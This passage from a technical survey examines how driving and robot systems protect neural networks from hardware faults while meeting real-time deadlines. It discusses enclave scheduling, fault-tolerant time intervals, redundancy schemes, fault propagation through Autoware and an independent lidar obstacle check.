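AlexNet took more than 40 times as long to run in the enclave as on the GPU, and PilotNet took 4.7 times as long. The enclave also has little memory, so programs that use it at the same time can delay each other. In one test, a second program made the first take 3.7 times as long on average and 120 times as long in the worst case. Xiang and colleagues therefore let only one task at a time use the enclave, and only one at a time use the GPU, which makes worst-case times easier to estimate.

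AegisDNN first measures two profiles for each layer. The time profile records the layer's longest observed running time on the GPU and in the enclave. For the SDC profile, the system injects faults into the layer's inputs or weights and counts how often the top-ranked class changes. In AlexNet, faults in 13 of the 22 layers had almost no effect on the result. Faults in the weights of layer 19 changed the answer most often, 39% of the time, but running this layer in the enclave added 262 milliseconds. Layer 17 would be a much worse choice to protect, because faults there changed the answer only 9% of the time and the enclave added 1,184 milliseconds. Three small layers in PilotNet ran faster in the enclave because transfers to and from the GPU took up so much of their time.

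These profiles cover layers one at a time, whereas the selection needs to know what happens when several are protected. AlexNet has about 4.2 million possible selections, and testing them all would take an estimated 33 years. Xiang and colleagues instead tested 1,024 random selections and used the results to fit a linear regression:

predicted SDC probability = c + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼyⱼ

The constant *c* is the probability without any protection. The variable *yⱼ* is 1 if layer *j* is protected, and *xⱼ* is 1 if the layer before it is also protected, so that the input is safe too. The coefficients *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are zero or negative because protection cannot raise the probability. For AlexNet, this took 72 hours.

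The predictions were off by an average of 1% to 5%, depending on the network. That is a lot when the target is 98% correct answers, so an engineer using this method should confirm the final selection with a separate fault-injection test.

The search for the best layers to protect works like FastFlip's version of the knapsack problem. It minimises utilisation while meeting a minimum dependability, which is the share of answers that the faults leave unchanged. For each stretch of consecutive layers, the search uses dynamic programming to compare leaving the first layer on the GPU, leaving the last layer there, and protecting the whole stretch. If it protects the whole stretch, it counts the transfers into and out of the enclave only once. It then combines up to five protected stretches per network.

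If every network reaches the minimum level of dependability and the tasks pass the schedulability test, the program tries higher levels and keeps the highest one that still passes. For seven networks, this took 243 milliseconds, while trying every combination would have taken an estimated two trillion years. With two networks, Xiang and colleagues could also run the exhaustive search, which took 508 seconds instead of 80 milliseconds and gave almost the same result.

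### How well AegisDNN met its deadlines

The first set of tasks represents a car with several cameras. Two copies of LeNet read traffic signs with deadlines of 30 and 50 milliseconds, two copies of PilotNet steer with deadlines of 50 and 80, and three copies of AlexNet classify objects with deadlines of 200 to 300. For this experiment, the schedulability test only required the total utilisation to stay within 100%. The table shows the results for random faults at the higher of two error rates, one wrong bit in a million:

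| Method | Missed deadlines | Answers unchanged by faults | Unchanged and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisDNN | 1.5% | 98% | 97% |
| Most vulnerable layers, regardless of cost | 96.9% | 89% | 2% |
| Every layer in the enclave | 97.15% | 100% | 2% |
| No protection | 0% | 82% | 82% |

Full protection gave correct answers that were nearly always too late, so the car would have been better off with no protection. Picking the most vulnerable layers regardless of how long they took to protect was no better. At a tenth of the error rate, that method missed no deadlines, but only 91% of its answers were unaffected by the faults, short of the 98% target. AegisDNN reached 98% and missed 0.1% of its deadlines. When the faults targeted the most sensitive bits at the higher error rate, AegisDNN delivered 92.9% of its answers unchanged and on time, compared with 57.9% without protection.

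A miss rate of 1.5% is acceptable only for soft deadlines. At that rate, a network that steers 20 times a second would miss a deadline about once every three seconds on average. Xiang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a hard real-time test, which extends the response-time formula to include time spent waiting for the GPU and the enclave. With the original deadlines, the tasks could not pass this test at any dependability of 80% or more.

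The tasks passed the test only after the researchers relaxed three deadlines, from 30 to 40 milliseconds for one LeNet, from 50 to 100 for one PilotNet and from 200 to 250 for one AlexNet. AegisDNN then missed no deadlines in ten minutes. With the original deadlines, a few tasks finished late, so the test had correctly rejected those deadlines. However, in ten minutes the LeNet with the 40-millisecond deadline ran at most 15,000 times, too few to rule out a miss rate of one in 5,000. The test is stronger evidence, but the worst-case times it relies on are only the longest observed.

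Extending PilotNet's deadline by 50 milliseconds is easy in an experiment, but a car at 50 km/h travels another 0.7 metres in that time. If the stopping distance sets the deadline, the engineer has to protect fewer layers or buy faster hardware instead of extending it.

The method applies to ordinary hardware errors better than its measured results do. The enclave protects data in memory, which safety-critical chips usually protect with ECC, and it does not check the processor's arithmetic. An error rate of one wrong bit in a million puts about 2,000 wrong bits in AlexNet's 61 million weights at once, far more than a single soft error would. Duplicating a layer roughly doubles its running time, while the enclave can multiply it by 40 or more, so duplicating every layer should miss far fewer deadlines than running every layer in the enclave did. An engineer could replace the enclave's running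 times with those of checksums and duplicated layers, measure the SDC profile for arithmetic errors, and keep the search and the schedulability tests.

### Choosing a chip for each layer

In a car with two hardware accelerators, designers can also choose where to run each layer. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) runs each layer once, on one of two simulated accelerators, and tries to minimise running time, energy use and the accuracy lost to faults. These goals conflict, so no single assignment is best. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates, finds a set of assignments that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

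From this set, the researchers chose the assignment that lost the least accuracy while taking at most 15% more time and using at most 50% more energy than one chosen without regard to faults. They allowed each accelerator at most three separate stretches of layers to limit transfers between chips.

With one value in ten corrupted, protection raised the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 47.5% to 57.3%. Debnath and colleagues report an average increase in running time of 2.4%, but they calculated it from the total running time of all five networks, and VGG16 accounts for three-quarters of that total. The plain average of the five networks' increases is 5.5%, and SqueezeNet took 14.8% longer.

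The benefit was much smaller at lower fault rates. With one value in a hundred corrupted, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. A soft error may corrupt a single value among millions, so the benefit for a car could be negligible. It is also unclear why moving a layer should make it safer, since the paper describes the same fault model and 16-bit number format for both accelerators. Moving layers makes more sense if one chip is known to be more reliable, for example because it uses lockstep execution or hardened flip-flops. The engineer could then run the most vulnerable layers on that chip.

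The method would also need changes before it could guarantee a deadline. It calculates running time as the sum of the layers' estimated times, leaving out the transfers between chips, which AegisDNN includes. An earlier system for the same two types of accelerator, *AFarePart* (2025), can reassign layers during operation if accuracy drops by more than 1%. In a car, every assignment the system might switch to would need its own worst-case times and schedulability test before the car goes on the road.

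## What to do when a check fails

A check that fails 1 millisecond before the deadline shows that a result is wrong but leaves no time to compute a new one. The car then needs a safe response that takes less than a millisecond, such as continuing with the previous result. The time set aside for this response is the reserve *r* in the knapsack problem. The size of this reserve depends on what the car does after a failed check and on how soon the fault could cause harm.

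### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 also limits the time for dealing with a fault. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain that the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event it could cause. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within this interval:

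detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, the reaction ends when the car reaches a safe state. In *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023) give two examples: the driver has taken over, or the car has stopped in a safe place.

The interval can span several frames because a wrong result does harm only after it has affected the car's movement for a while. Suppose a permanent fault hides a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. By the stopping formula, the brakes must take hold within about 1,000 milliseconds, or ten frames. If the vehicle is only 21 metres away, the limit falls to about 355 milliseconds.

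A wrong steering command can leave less time to react. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues studied a BMW system with two channels, each able to drive the car. Its safety goals allow 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback after a failure, and another 200 milliseconds for the car to start slowing down after the switch. The goals allow 0 milliseconds for a collision caused by leaving the planned path, so the design has to prevent this error instead of reacting to it.

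Engineers can record exactly when they inject a fault, but they usually rely on judgement to decide when the hazard begins, as Jones and colleagues point out. They propose using a collision-risk score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The engineer injects a fault and measures how long the score takes to pass a threshold. The shortest time found for each hazard is used as the interval from fault to hazard. This method is more consistent than judgement alone, but someone still has to choose the threshold and the driving situations.

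The choice of driving scenes strongly affects what a fault test finds. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) presents *DriveFI*, a tool that uses a statistical model of the driving software to find dangerous faults. Of the 561 faults it identified, 460 led to safety hazards, all in just 68 scenes. A test without those scenes would have missed these hazards.

Detection can also use up much of the interval if the system waits to confirm that a fault is real. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports that a robot detected a stalled neural processor in about 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. A sensor fault took 2,010 milliseconds to detect because the designers had set a 2-second threshold to ignore brief disturbances. That wait would be far too long for the car in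 the example above.

### Which checks can run over several frames

A permanent fault persists from one frame to the next, so the car can spread the search for it over several frames. After running checksums on every group of layers, the example car has 9 milliseconds left in each frame. If the engineer can split the two largest groups, the car could use that time to repeat the 40-millisecond network in pieces over five frames, on a different part of the chip. A fault that appears just after the car has checked the affected piece would go undetected for up to 500 milliseconds. BMW's two 200-millisecond limits for the reaction bring the total to 900 milliseconds, which is soon enough for the obstacle 30 metres away but not for the one at 21 metres.

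Repeating a fifth of the network per frame does not work for soft errors. They usually disappear with the frame, so this would catch only about a fifth of them. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) found that a single flipped bit could add more than 100 false objects to an image or remove about 90% of the correct detections. Tracking software can often smooth over one such frame, but not the effects of a bit permanently stuck at 1, which in their tests produced false objects throughout a video sequence.

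A check can also compare the results from successive frames. *DiverseAV*, the system in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* by Jha, Cui and colleagues, runs two copies of the driving software and sends them alternate frames. Each copy does about half the work, so one processor is enough, although the copies need twice the memory. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a large difference between the two copies' steering, throttle or brake commands indicates a fault. Even a permanent fault tends to affect the copies differently, because they process different pixel values.

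In simulated driving with faults injected into the GPU, DiverseAV caught 87.3% of the faults that endangered the car, and 87% of its alarms came from such faults. It raised no alarms in fault-free runs. Looking for sudden changes in a single copy's commands worked much worse, with corresponding figures of 52% and 17%. Jha and colleagues assume that the car has a separate fallback system that brings it to a safe state after an alarm. At ten frames a second, the second command arrives 100 milliseconds after the first, so the car may already have acted on a wrong command. The method is therefore more useful for errors that must persist to cause harm than for those where a single wrong command is dangerous.

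### Possible reactions and their worst-case times

The table shows the options for the example car when it runs checksums on all five groups. Restarting the computer takes about 40 seconds in the robot described above, and the other times follow from the example:

| Reaction | Time | Effect on the current frame |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun group C, D or E | 8, 6 or 4 ms | Correct result on time |
| Rerun group A or B | 12 or 10 ms | Result 3 or 1 ms late |
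| Rerun the whole network | 40 ms | Result 31 ms late |
| Keep the previous result | under 1 ms | On time, but with data 100 ms older |
| Run a small obstacle detector | 4 ms | On time, but covers only obstacles directly ahead |
| Slow from 50 to 40 km/h | 0.5 s with firm braking | Needs another result to steer by |
| Stop from 50 km/h | 2.3 s with firm braking | Needs another result to steer by |
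| Restart the computer | about 40 s | No result |

The 9 milliseconds are enough to rerun group C, D or E, but not A or B. Groups C, D and E account for 75% of the network's vulnerability, and the checksums catch 90% of harmful errors. The car can therefore correct 67.5% of harmful errors within the frame. It detects another 22.5% too late to rerun the group, and the checks miss the remaining 10%.

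The car has no time to check the new result for C, because running C with its checksum takes 9.2 milliseconds. It also has to read each checksum before it starts the next group. If it reads them all at the end, an error in C means rerunning C, D and E, which takes 18 milliseconds. A separate checksum for every layer would shorten the reruns. If group A consists of ten equal layers, repeating one takes 1.2 milliseconds, so the car could correct errors in A as well.

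The plan with 95.5% coverage leaves only 0.5 milliseconds before the deadline. If the two copies of group E disagree, a third run would finish 3.5 milliseconds late, so this plan can detect errors but not correct them on time. An engineer has to decide whether another 5.5 percentage points of detection are worth more than the ability to correct two-thirds of all harmful errors on time. If the previous result is a safe substitute in nearly every scene, the extra detection may be the better choice.

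**Rerunning the network.** A full rerun can also delay later frames. If all the programs share one processor, the frame with the error finishes after 131 milliseconds, which is 31 milliseconds late. Each later frame takes up to 91 milliseconds, so it may make up only 9 milliseconds of the delay. In the worst case, the next three results are late by 22, 13 and 4 milliseconds. Dropping the next frame would end the backlog at once.

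The system can keep the result from the previous frame. This takes almost no time, and the tracking software can estimate how far each object has moved since. But the previous result doesn't include a pedestrian who first appears in the failed frame, so the car would brake 100 milliseconds later. That delay can cause a collision if the car would otherwise have barely stopped in time. Liu and colleagues skipped frames to save time and found that the number of frames the car can do without depends on the scene.

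**Switching to a smaller network.** The time left to run a smaller network depends on where the error occurs. If the checksum on group A fails, the car has used only 13.8 of the 55 milliseconds allotted to the network, so it could abandon the large network and run one that takes up to 41. If the checksum on group E fails, it has 9 milliseconds left. The engineer has to choose a smaller network that fits in 9 milliseconds or provide a different fallback for each group. The smaller network's weights also have to be in memory already, because loading them from storage could take longer than running the network.

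**Slowing down or stopping.** Slowing down extends the deadline for computation. With an obstacle 21 metres away, the stopping formula leaves 105 milliseconds at 50 km/h but 714 at 40 km/h, which is plenty for a full rerun if the processor can also keep up with new frames. Abella and colleagues mention a lower speed as a possible safe state for a car whose braking system has faults too often.

A full stop takes longer, and the car has to keep steering until it stops. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 17 seconds and 278 metres. A fail-safe system can switch off after a fault, while a fail-operational system must keep working. A car without an attentive driver needs a fail-operational system at least until it has stopped. In the BMW design, the fallback channel keeps driving while the car prompts the driver to take over, and the car slows down if the driver does not respond. In the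 robot, a second computer keeps working while the first restarts. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than half a kilometre during a 40-second restart.

### Average overhead and the worst frame

Researchers often report the average overhead of a protection method, which can hide missed deadlines. Repeating doubtful inferences adds 17% more computation on average, or 6.8 milliseconds per frame in the example, which seems to fit easily into the slack. But the repeated frames, about one in six, need twice the network time:

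| Method | Average network time | Longest network time | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat doubtful inferences | 46.8 ms | 80 ms | 125 ms |
| Checksums on all groups | 46 ms | 46 ms | 91 ms |
| Checksums, with a rerun of C after an alarm | about 46 ms | 54 ms | 99 ms |

For simplicity, the table uses a fixed time of 40 milliseconds for each run of the network. The three averages are nearly the same, but the first method would miss a deadline more than once a second.

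Engineers also have to reserve enough time for the slowest recovery from an error, not just the average one. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), which studies processors for spacecraft, notes that restarting a program after a fault wastes half its running time on average. A fault near the end wastes almost all of it. The paper proposes a faster recovery mechanism in hardware so that two processor cores in lockstep can meet real-time limits.

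### NAPER: two different networks and postponed repairs

To recover within the deadline, a system can postpone the repair and use another network in the meantime. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for small computers whose memory suffers bit flips. Instead of three identical copies, it runs two networks with the same structure but different weights, each trained from different random starting values. Averaging their outputs usually gives a more accurate answer than either network alone, whereas identical copies add no accuracy.

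For each pair of corresponding weights, NAPER also stores their sum:

δ = θ₁ + θ₂

Before using a layer, the system checks whether this equation still holds. This single comparison covers both networks, but a mismatch does not show which of the three numbers is wrong. The system checks each network separately only after a mismatch, by comparing a checksum of its weights in that layer with a stored value.

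For example, suppose θ₁ is 0.5 and θ₂ is 0.25, so δ is 0.75. If a bit flip changes θ₁ to 8, the sum no longer equals δ, and the checksum shows that the first network is damaged. The system can restore the weight by calculating 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With other numbers, rounding may change the last digits of the restored weight, but this should hardly affect the answer. The method can repair any number of bit flips in a layer as long as they affect only one of the three sets of numbers.

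The repair can wait until after the next answer. NAPER stops running the damaged network and uses the healthy one alone, which is less accurate than the average of both but keeps the answer on time. It then repairs the damaged layers in the time left before the next input arrives, continuing in later gaps if necessary. A new inference can start only if the longest observed times for checking and running the network fit before the deadline.

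Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks in devices. With a 200-millisecond deadline, the accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | about 75% |
| NAPER | about 74% |
| Triplication | about 67% |

Triplication was less accurate because it had to use a smaller network. NAPER ran about 40% faster, with or without bit flips, mainly because it makes one comparison instead of two. It does not save memory, since two networks and their sums take up as much space as three copies.

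In a second test, the system processed 50 images at four per second while the researchers injected bit flips five times. NAPER and triplication met every deadline, but a method that reloaded damaged weights from disk missed some. The researchers averaged the results over ten trials, or 500 images, so by the rule for tests without failures, NAPER's true miss rate could be as high as 0.6%.

Rajagede and colleagues designed NAPER for soft real-time systems such as surveillance cameras, which can tolerate an occasional late answer. NAPER protects only stored weights, which many car computers already protect with ECC. It can't detect an arithmetic error by comparing the two networks' outputs, because these differ even on healthy hardware. The tests used small images, so they do not show whether two networks would match the accuracy of one large object detector.

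The check could also be too slow for a large network. If each network has 0.5 gigabytes of weights, the system has to read 1.5 gigabytes to compare the weights with their sums. At 50 gigabytes a second, this takes 30 milliseconds, twice the slack in the example. Switching to a healthy network first and repairing the other later is more widely useful than this check.

### How many missed deadlines a controller can tolerate

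Steering software corrects a car's course many times a second, so it can often make up for one missing command. Researchers describe this tolerance with weakly hard constraints, such as "at most 2 missed deadlines in any 10 runs". *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses these constraints to make time for error checks.

In their example, four tasks share a processor, and each takes 1 unit of time. Three repeat every 3, 5 and 6 units, and the fourth, a controller, repeats every 10. If the more frequent tasks run first, the response-time formula from the previous section shows that the controller finishes after at most 5 units. Running it twice to detect errors raises this to 9, which is still on time. A third run after a mismatch raises it to 12, so the controller misses its deadline. Its next run starts late but finishes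 at time 18, before its deadline at time 20. One error therefore causes one missed deadline, which is acceptable if the controller tolerates 2 missed deadlines in 10.

When a computation misses its deadline, the system can stop it or let it finish, and can either repeat the last command or send a zero. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues compared the combinations on four simulated control systems in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. Repeating the last command kept most of the systems closer to their intended path than sending a zero did. Letting the late computation finish was never the best option.

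One of the systems was a model racing car whose controller runs every 20 milliseconds. The researchers calculated how far the car could stray from its intended path if the system stopped late computations and sent zeros instead. The safety limit was 0.01 in the model's units. If the controller never missed two deadlines in a row, the deviation stayed below 0.0070. With two misses in a row, the upper bound rose to 0.0169, so the calculation could no longer guarantee safety, although the true deviation may be smaller. The car was stable in both cases, so it would eventually return to its path, but it could hit something before then.

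According to *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), running a controller less often so that it never misses a deadline can make control worse in normal operation if misses would otherwise be rare. The same could apply to a car that processes fewer frames to make time for checks.

These results do not show that a car can safely lose one camera frame. A 100-millisecond frame lasts as long as five runs of the model car's controller, and the calculation covers a car following a known path, not one that has to notice a new pedestrian. For perception, the engineer has to work out the tolerance from the stopping distance and test it in difficult scenes.

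Tolerating single misses helps distinguish harmless alarms from serious ones. Soft errors are so rare that two alarms within a second almost certainly have another cause, such as a permanent fault. The car could therefore rerun a layer or keep the previous result after the first alarm, and slow down if another follows within ten frames. If false checksum alarms are independent and occur every 33 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, two would occur that close together about once every 1,100 hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would still have about 900 unnecessary slowdowns a day, so a car should first reduce its speed modestly rather than make an emergency stop.

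## Dividing protection across the driving system

A hardware error can cause a wrong brake command even if the network's output is correct, because it can affect the programs that turn detected objects into a path, a speed and a brake pressure. These programs need much less computing time than the network, so protecting them takes less time too. The network can also fail to recognise a pedestrian when the chip has no faults, and checksums and identical copies would not catch this. Protections against all these risks must share the same few milliseconds of slack.

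### Which programs let errors through

Gan, Whatmough and colleagues, in *BRAUM* (2022), injected 14,196 faults into 23 of Autoware's programs as it drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some were random bit flips in the main processor's registers. Others imitated attacks and software bugs, for example by removing a detected object or shifting the car's estimated position. For each program, the researchers measured the error propagation rate, which is the share of injected errors that changed the commands to the steering, throttle or brakes:

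| Program | Task | Error propagation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven perception programs | Detect, track and combine objects | 0% |
| ndt_matching | Locates the car on the map | 23.4% |
| pure_pursuit | Steers along the planned path | 17.8% |
| velocity_set | Sets the speed | 36.3% |
| twist_filter | Smooths the commands | 69.2% |
| twist_gate | Passes on the final command | 80.6% |
| decision_maker | Selects a state, such as driving or stopping | 100% |

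Errors in perception had no effect because Autoware combines several sensors. It compares the objects found by camera with those found by lidar and discards a camera detection that has no match. It then adds the raw lidar points to the map used for planning, so an object missing from the list of detected objects still appears as an obstacle. The last programs in the chain have no second source of data. Smoothing reduces small errors in the commands but lets large ones through.

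The object detector may still need protection despite its 0% result. Each program received about 620 faults on average, so by the rule for tests without failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%. The detector is also exposed to faults for much longer. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports that camera detection takes 42.2 milliseconds per frame, while twist_gate takes less than 0.1. At a constant fault rate, if 0.5% of the detector's faults caused wrong commands, it would produce more than twice as many as twist_gate. The bit flips also affected only the main processor, not the GPU's arithmetic, and a car without lidar would lack much of the masking.

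The control programs are still the best place to start, because protecting them takes little time. Pure_pursuit, twist_filter and twist_gate each take less than 0.1 milliseconds. Running each one three times would add at most 0.6 milliseconds, or 4% of the example car's slack.

### Matching the protection to the program

Gan and colleagues grade each program by what happens to its errors later in the chain. The grades, from weakest to strongest, are no masking, attenuation and full masking. Suppose the output of program N₀ reaches the brakes by two routes, one through N₁, N₂ and N₄ and the other through N₃ and N₄. Its grade is

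F(N₀) = min(max(F(N₁), F(N₂), F(N₄)), max(F(N₃), F(N₄)))

Each route gets the grade of the strongest masking along it, and the program gets the lowest grade among its routes. If N₁ masks every error on one route, but on another N₃ only reduces errors and N₄ does nothing, N₀ gets the grade "attenuation".

The system compares a program's output with the average of the last ten frames and reruns the program if the two differ too much. It also replaces unusual inputs with more typical values. The system skips these checks if later programs mask all errors, and it allows larger deviations if they only reduce errors.

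The researchers tested this on four programs. It reduced error propagation by 90.1% compared with no protection, and running time by 47.2% compared with always-on output checks. The 90.1% is slightly higher than the paper's figures for the individual programs suggest. The propagation rate fell from 80.6% to 8.3% for twist_gate, from 69.2% to 8.8% for twist_filter and from 36.3% to 7.6% for velocity_set, which are reductions of 79% to 90%. The fourth program, lidar detection, had a rate of 0% even without protection.

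Most of the remaining errors came from the protection itself. In twist_gate, false alarms accounted for 97.3% of the failures. In these cases, the input had changed suddenly for a good reason, and the system replaced it with an average. Emergency braking is also a sudden change, so such a check could weaken the brake command in an emergency. Comparing two copies avoids this problem because both copies change together.

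The grades also create a timing risk. Some masking depends on the situation, so the system predicts that each program will behave as it did in the previous frame. This prediction was wrong 2.7% of the time, and the system then had to rerun part of the frame. If that rate applies to every frame, a car processing ten frames a second would need a rerun about every four seconds, and engineers would have to reserve time for it.

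### Response time and stopping distance

Wan and colleagues developed the idea into what they call vulnerability-adaptive protection. They use outlier checks for perception and localisation, where false alarms are rare. For planning and control, they run two copies on separate hardware and save intermediate states from which a program can restart. The table shows their results for a vehicle travelling at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s²:

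| Protection | Response time | Distance needed to avoid an object | Errors that changed the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 46.5% |
| Outlier checks everywhere | 245 ms | 5.47 m | 24.2% |
| Every program run twice in sequence | 347 ms | 6.05 m | 11.7% |
| Restart from saved states everywhere | 610 ms | 7.56 m | 0% |
| Three complete computers | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 0% |
| Adaptive protection | 173 ms | 5.05 m | 0% |

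The adaptive design adds 9 milliseconds, during which the car travels 5 centimetres at this speed and about 13 at 50 km/h. It increases the energy used for automated driving by 4%, whereas using three computers raises the power from 175 to 473 watts. Applying outlier checks everywhere is slow mainly because planning takes 106 milliseconds instead of 35 when genuine changes trigger reruns.

The average delay of 9 milliseconds would fit into the example car's slack, but rerunning the perception software would take much longer. Wan and colleagues also conclude that their design can satisfy ASIL D, but a simulation without failures can't show this, because meeting the target depends on the chip's raw fault rate and on errors far too rare to appear in a few thousand runs.

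A drone can tolerate even less overhead from protection, because a slower response forces it to fly more slowly and extra hardware adds weight. In a simulator, adaptive protection reduced failed missions from 12.2% to 0% and lowered the average speed only from 2.79 to 2.77 m/s. Running everything twice reduced the speed to 2.14 m/s and missions per battery charge from 5.6 to 4.3, and 3% of missions still failed. Planning and control took 21% of the drone's computing time, so these later stages don't always take as little computing time as they do in Autoware.

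### When one network does most of the work

Many newer driving models have no boundary between perception and planning. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses a single network to estimate the lanes, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) that the network's final layers calculate distances and speeds as plain weighted sums, which cannot mask errors from earlier layers. Openpilot also lacks Autoware's later check against raw lidar data.

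In robots that combine a large and a small model, the pattern can reverse, with the model that needs more computation also being more fragile. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a system that plays Minecraft. A language model with 8 billion weights breaks a task into steps, and a smaller network chooses each movement. The language model needs about 50 times as many multiplications per run. The success rate collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong in the large model's calculations, while the small model kept working at error rates up to about 1 in 10,000.

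Xie and colleagues give two reasons. First, a wrong plan misdirects hundreds of movements, whereas the system can correct a wrong movement at the next step. Second, large language models produce a few very large intermediate values, and an error in one of these distorts the rest because the layers that follow rescale all values by a common statistic.

To reduce this effect, the researchers multiply certain weight matrices by a fixed matrix H before the model goes into use, and the next layer's weights by its transpose, Hᵀ. This spreads the large values more evenly and adds no running time. The output stays the same because HHᵀ is the identity matrix. Range checks built into the circuits add only 0.08% to the chip's area.

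Results from Minecraft are weak evidence about driving, where a model that plans a new path for every frame can replace a wrong one within 100 milliseconds. The game's long-lived plan is more like the scene interpretation that some driving models store and reuse, which is another reason to check stored results.

The main lesson from Autoware therefore has to change for a single large network. Engineers should decide what protection to use based on how long a result stays in use and how directly it affects braking, rather than whether it belongs to perception or planning. The network may already take hundreds of milliseconds, which leaves no time for a second run, but the small control program that converts its path into commands is still easy to duplicate.

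### What identical copies cannot catch

Comparing the outputs of two copies of a network can reveal hardware errors, but not mistakes the network makes when the hardware works correctly. For example, if the training images never showed the underside of an overturned lorry, two copies with the same weights can both receive an image of one and report an empty road, and the comparison will pass. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

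Networks with different designs or training data can catch some of these mistakes. If each of three networks misses a pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote fails in about 3 frames in a million, an improvement of more than 300-fold over a single network. But networks trained on similar images tend to fail on the same scenes. If all three share a tenth of their misses, the vote fails in at least 100 frames in a million, and the improvement is at most tenfold. Running three different networks also takes as long as running three identical ones.

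Another approach is to estimate how unsure the network is. Dropout sampling does this by running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a study of text classifiers, 20 such runs took 21.1 seconds per batch, compared with 1.6 seconds for a score calculated from ordinary confidences. *U-SEG* (2026) describes the same trade-off between speed and the quality of the uncertainty estimate for networks that label every pixel of an image.

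Only some detectors of unfamiliar inputs are quicker. In *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), methods that run the network a second time took more than three times as long as reading off its highest confidence when processing only a few images at once, as a car does. Avoiding the second run roughly halved the overhead.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a method that needs only one run. It adds up the errors in the predicted movements of other road users and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. This takes very little computation, but the errors must accumulate first, so the method suits gradual changes better than a sudden obstacle.

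The driving system must also respond suitably to an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a car may have to treat a blurred road sign differently from a type of sign it has never seen. A single uncertainty score does not distinguish between these two cases.

### A simple, independent obstacle check

Bansal and colleagues add a separate check that uses no neural network. It uses the angle between neighbouring lidar points to separate the ground from obstacles, then groups the obstacle points. It doesn't classify the obstacles, because the car must avoid all of them. If the check finds an obstacle in the car's path that the main software has missed, it applies the brakes.

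The method's advantage is that engineers can calculate what it will detect. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the settings. This gives the distance *D* at which the car is sure to detect an obstacle of a certain minimum height. Solving the earlier stopping formula for speed gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

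Here *a* is the deceleration and *L* is the response time. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues obtain a speed of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

That speed is somewhat optimistic because it is based on a response time of 10 milliseconds. In the same paper, the check took up to 38.4 milliseconds and the comparison with the main software up to 9.8. Adding the 100-millisecond wait for new sensor data and the 150-millisecond brake delay assumed earlier lowers the safe speed to about 56 km/h, even with the paper's firm deceleration of 7.5 m/s².

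The evidence for the check is good but limited. In 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. The check found 7,402 of them by the automatic criteria, and manual inspection attributed the other 163 to inaccurate labels or to one vehicle split into two parts. When the researchers hid a stationary vehicle from the main software in a simulator, the results up to the calculated speed limit were the same as when the car braked from the start.

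The check does not fit into the example car's 15 milliseconds in the worst case, but it doesn't have to wait for the network. It can run on a spare core of the main processor at the same time, so only the comparison adds to the response time. The table compares the main options for the example car. The times for networks assume 40 milliseconds per run:

| Check | Added time in the example car | Hardware errors caught | Network mistakes caught |
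|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on every layer | 6 ms | Most large errors in matrix products | None |
| Three different networks in sequence | 80 ms | Most | Those the networks do not share |
| 20 runs with dropout | 760 ms | Some | Some unfamiliar scenes |
| Detector that needs a second run | About 80 ms | Few | Some unfamiliar scenes |
| Lidar obstacle check on a spare core | Up to 9.8 ms | Missing obstacles | Missing obstacles |

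The obstacle check is the only practical option that covers both hardware errors and the network's own mistakes, because it can catch a missed pedestrian whether the cause was a bit flip or poor training. But it doesn't catch false objects, wrong steering commands or planning errors. Its guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and fog shortens the lidar's range. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which builds on the same design, adds that the check can intervene only by bringing the car to a full stop, which can make the car too cautious.

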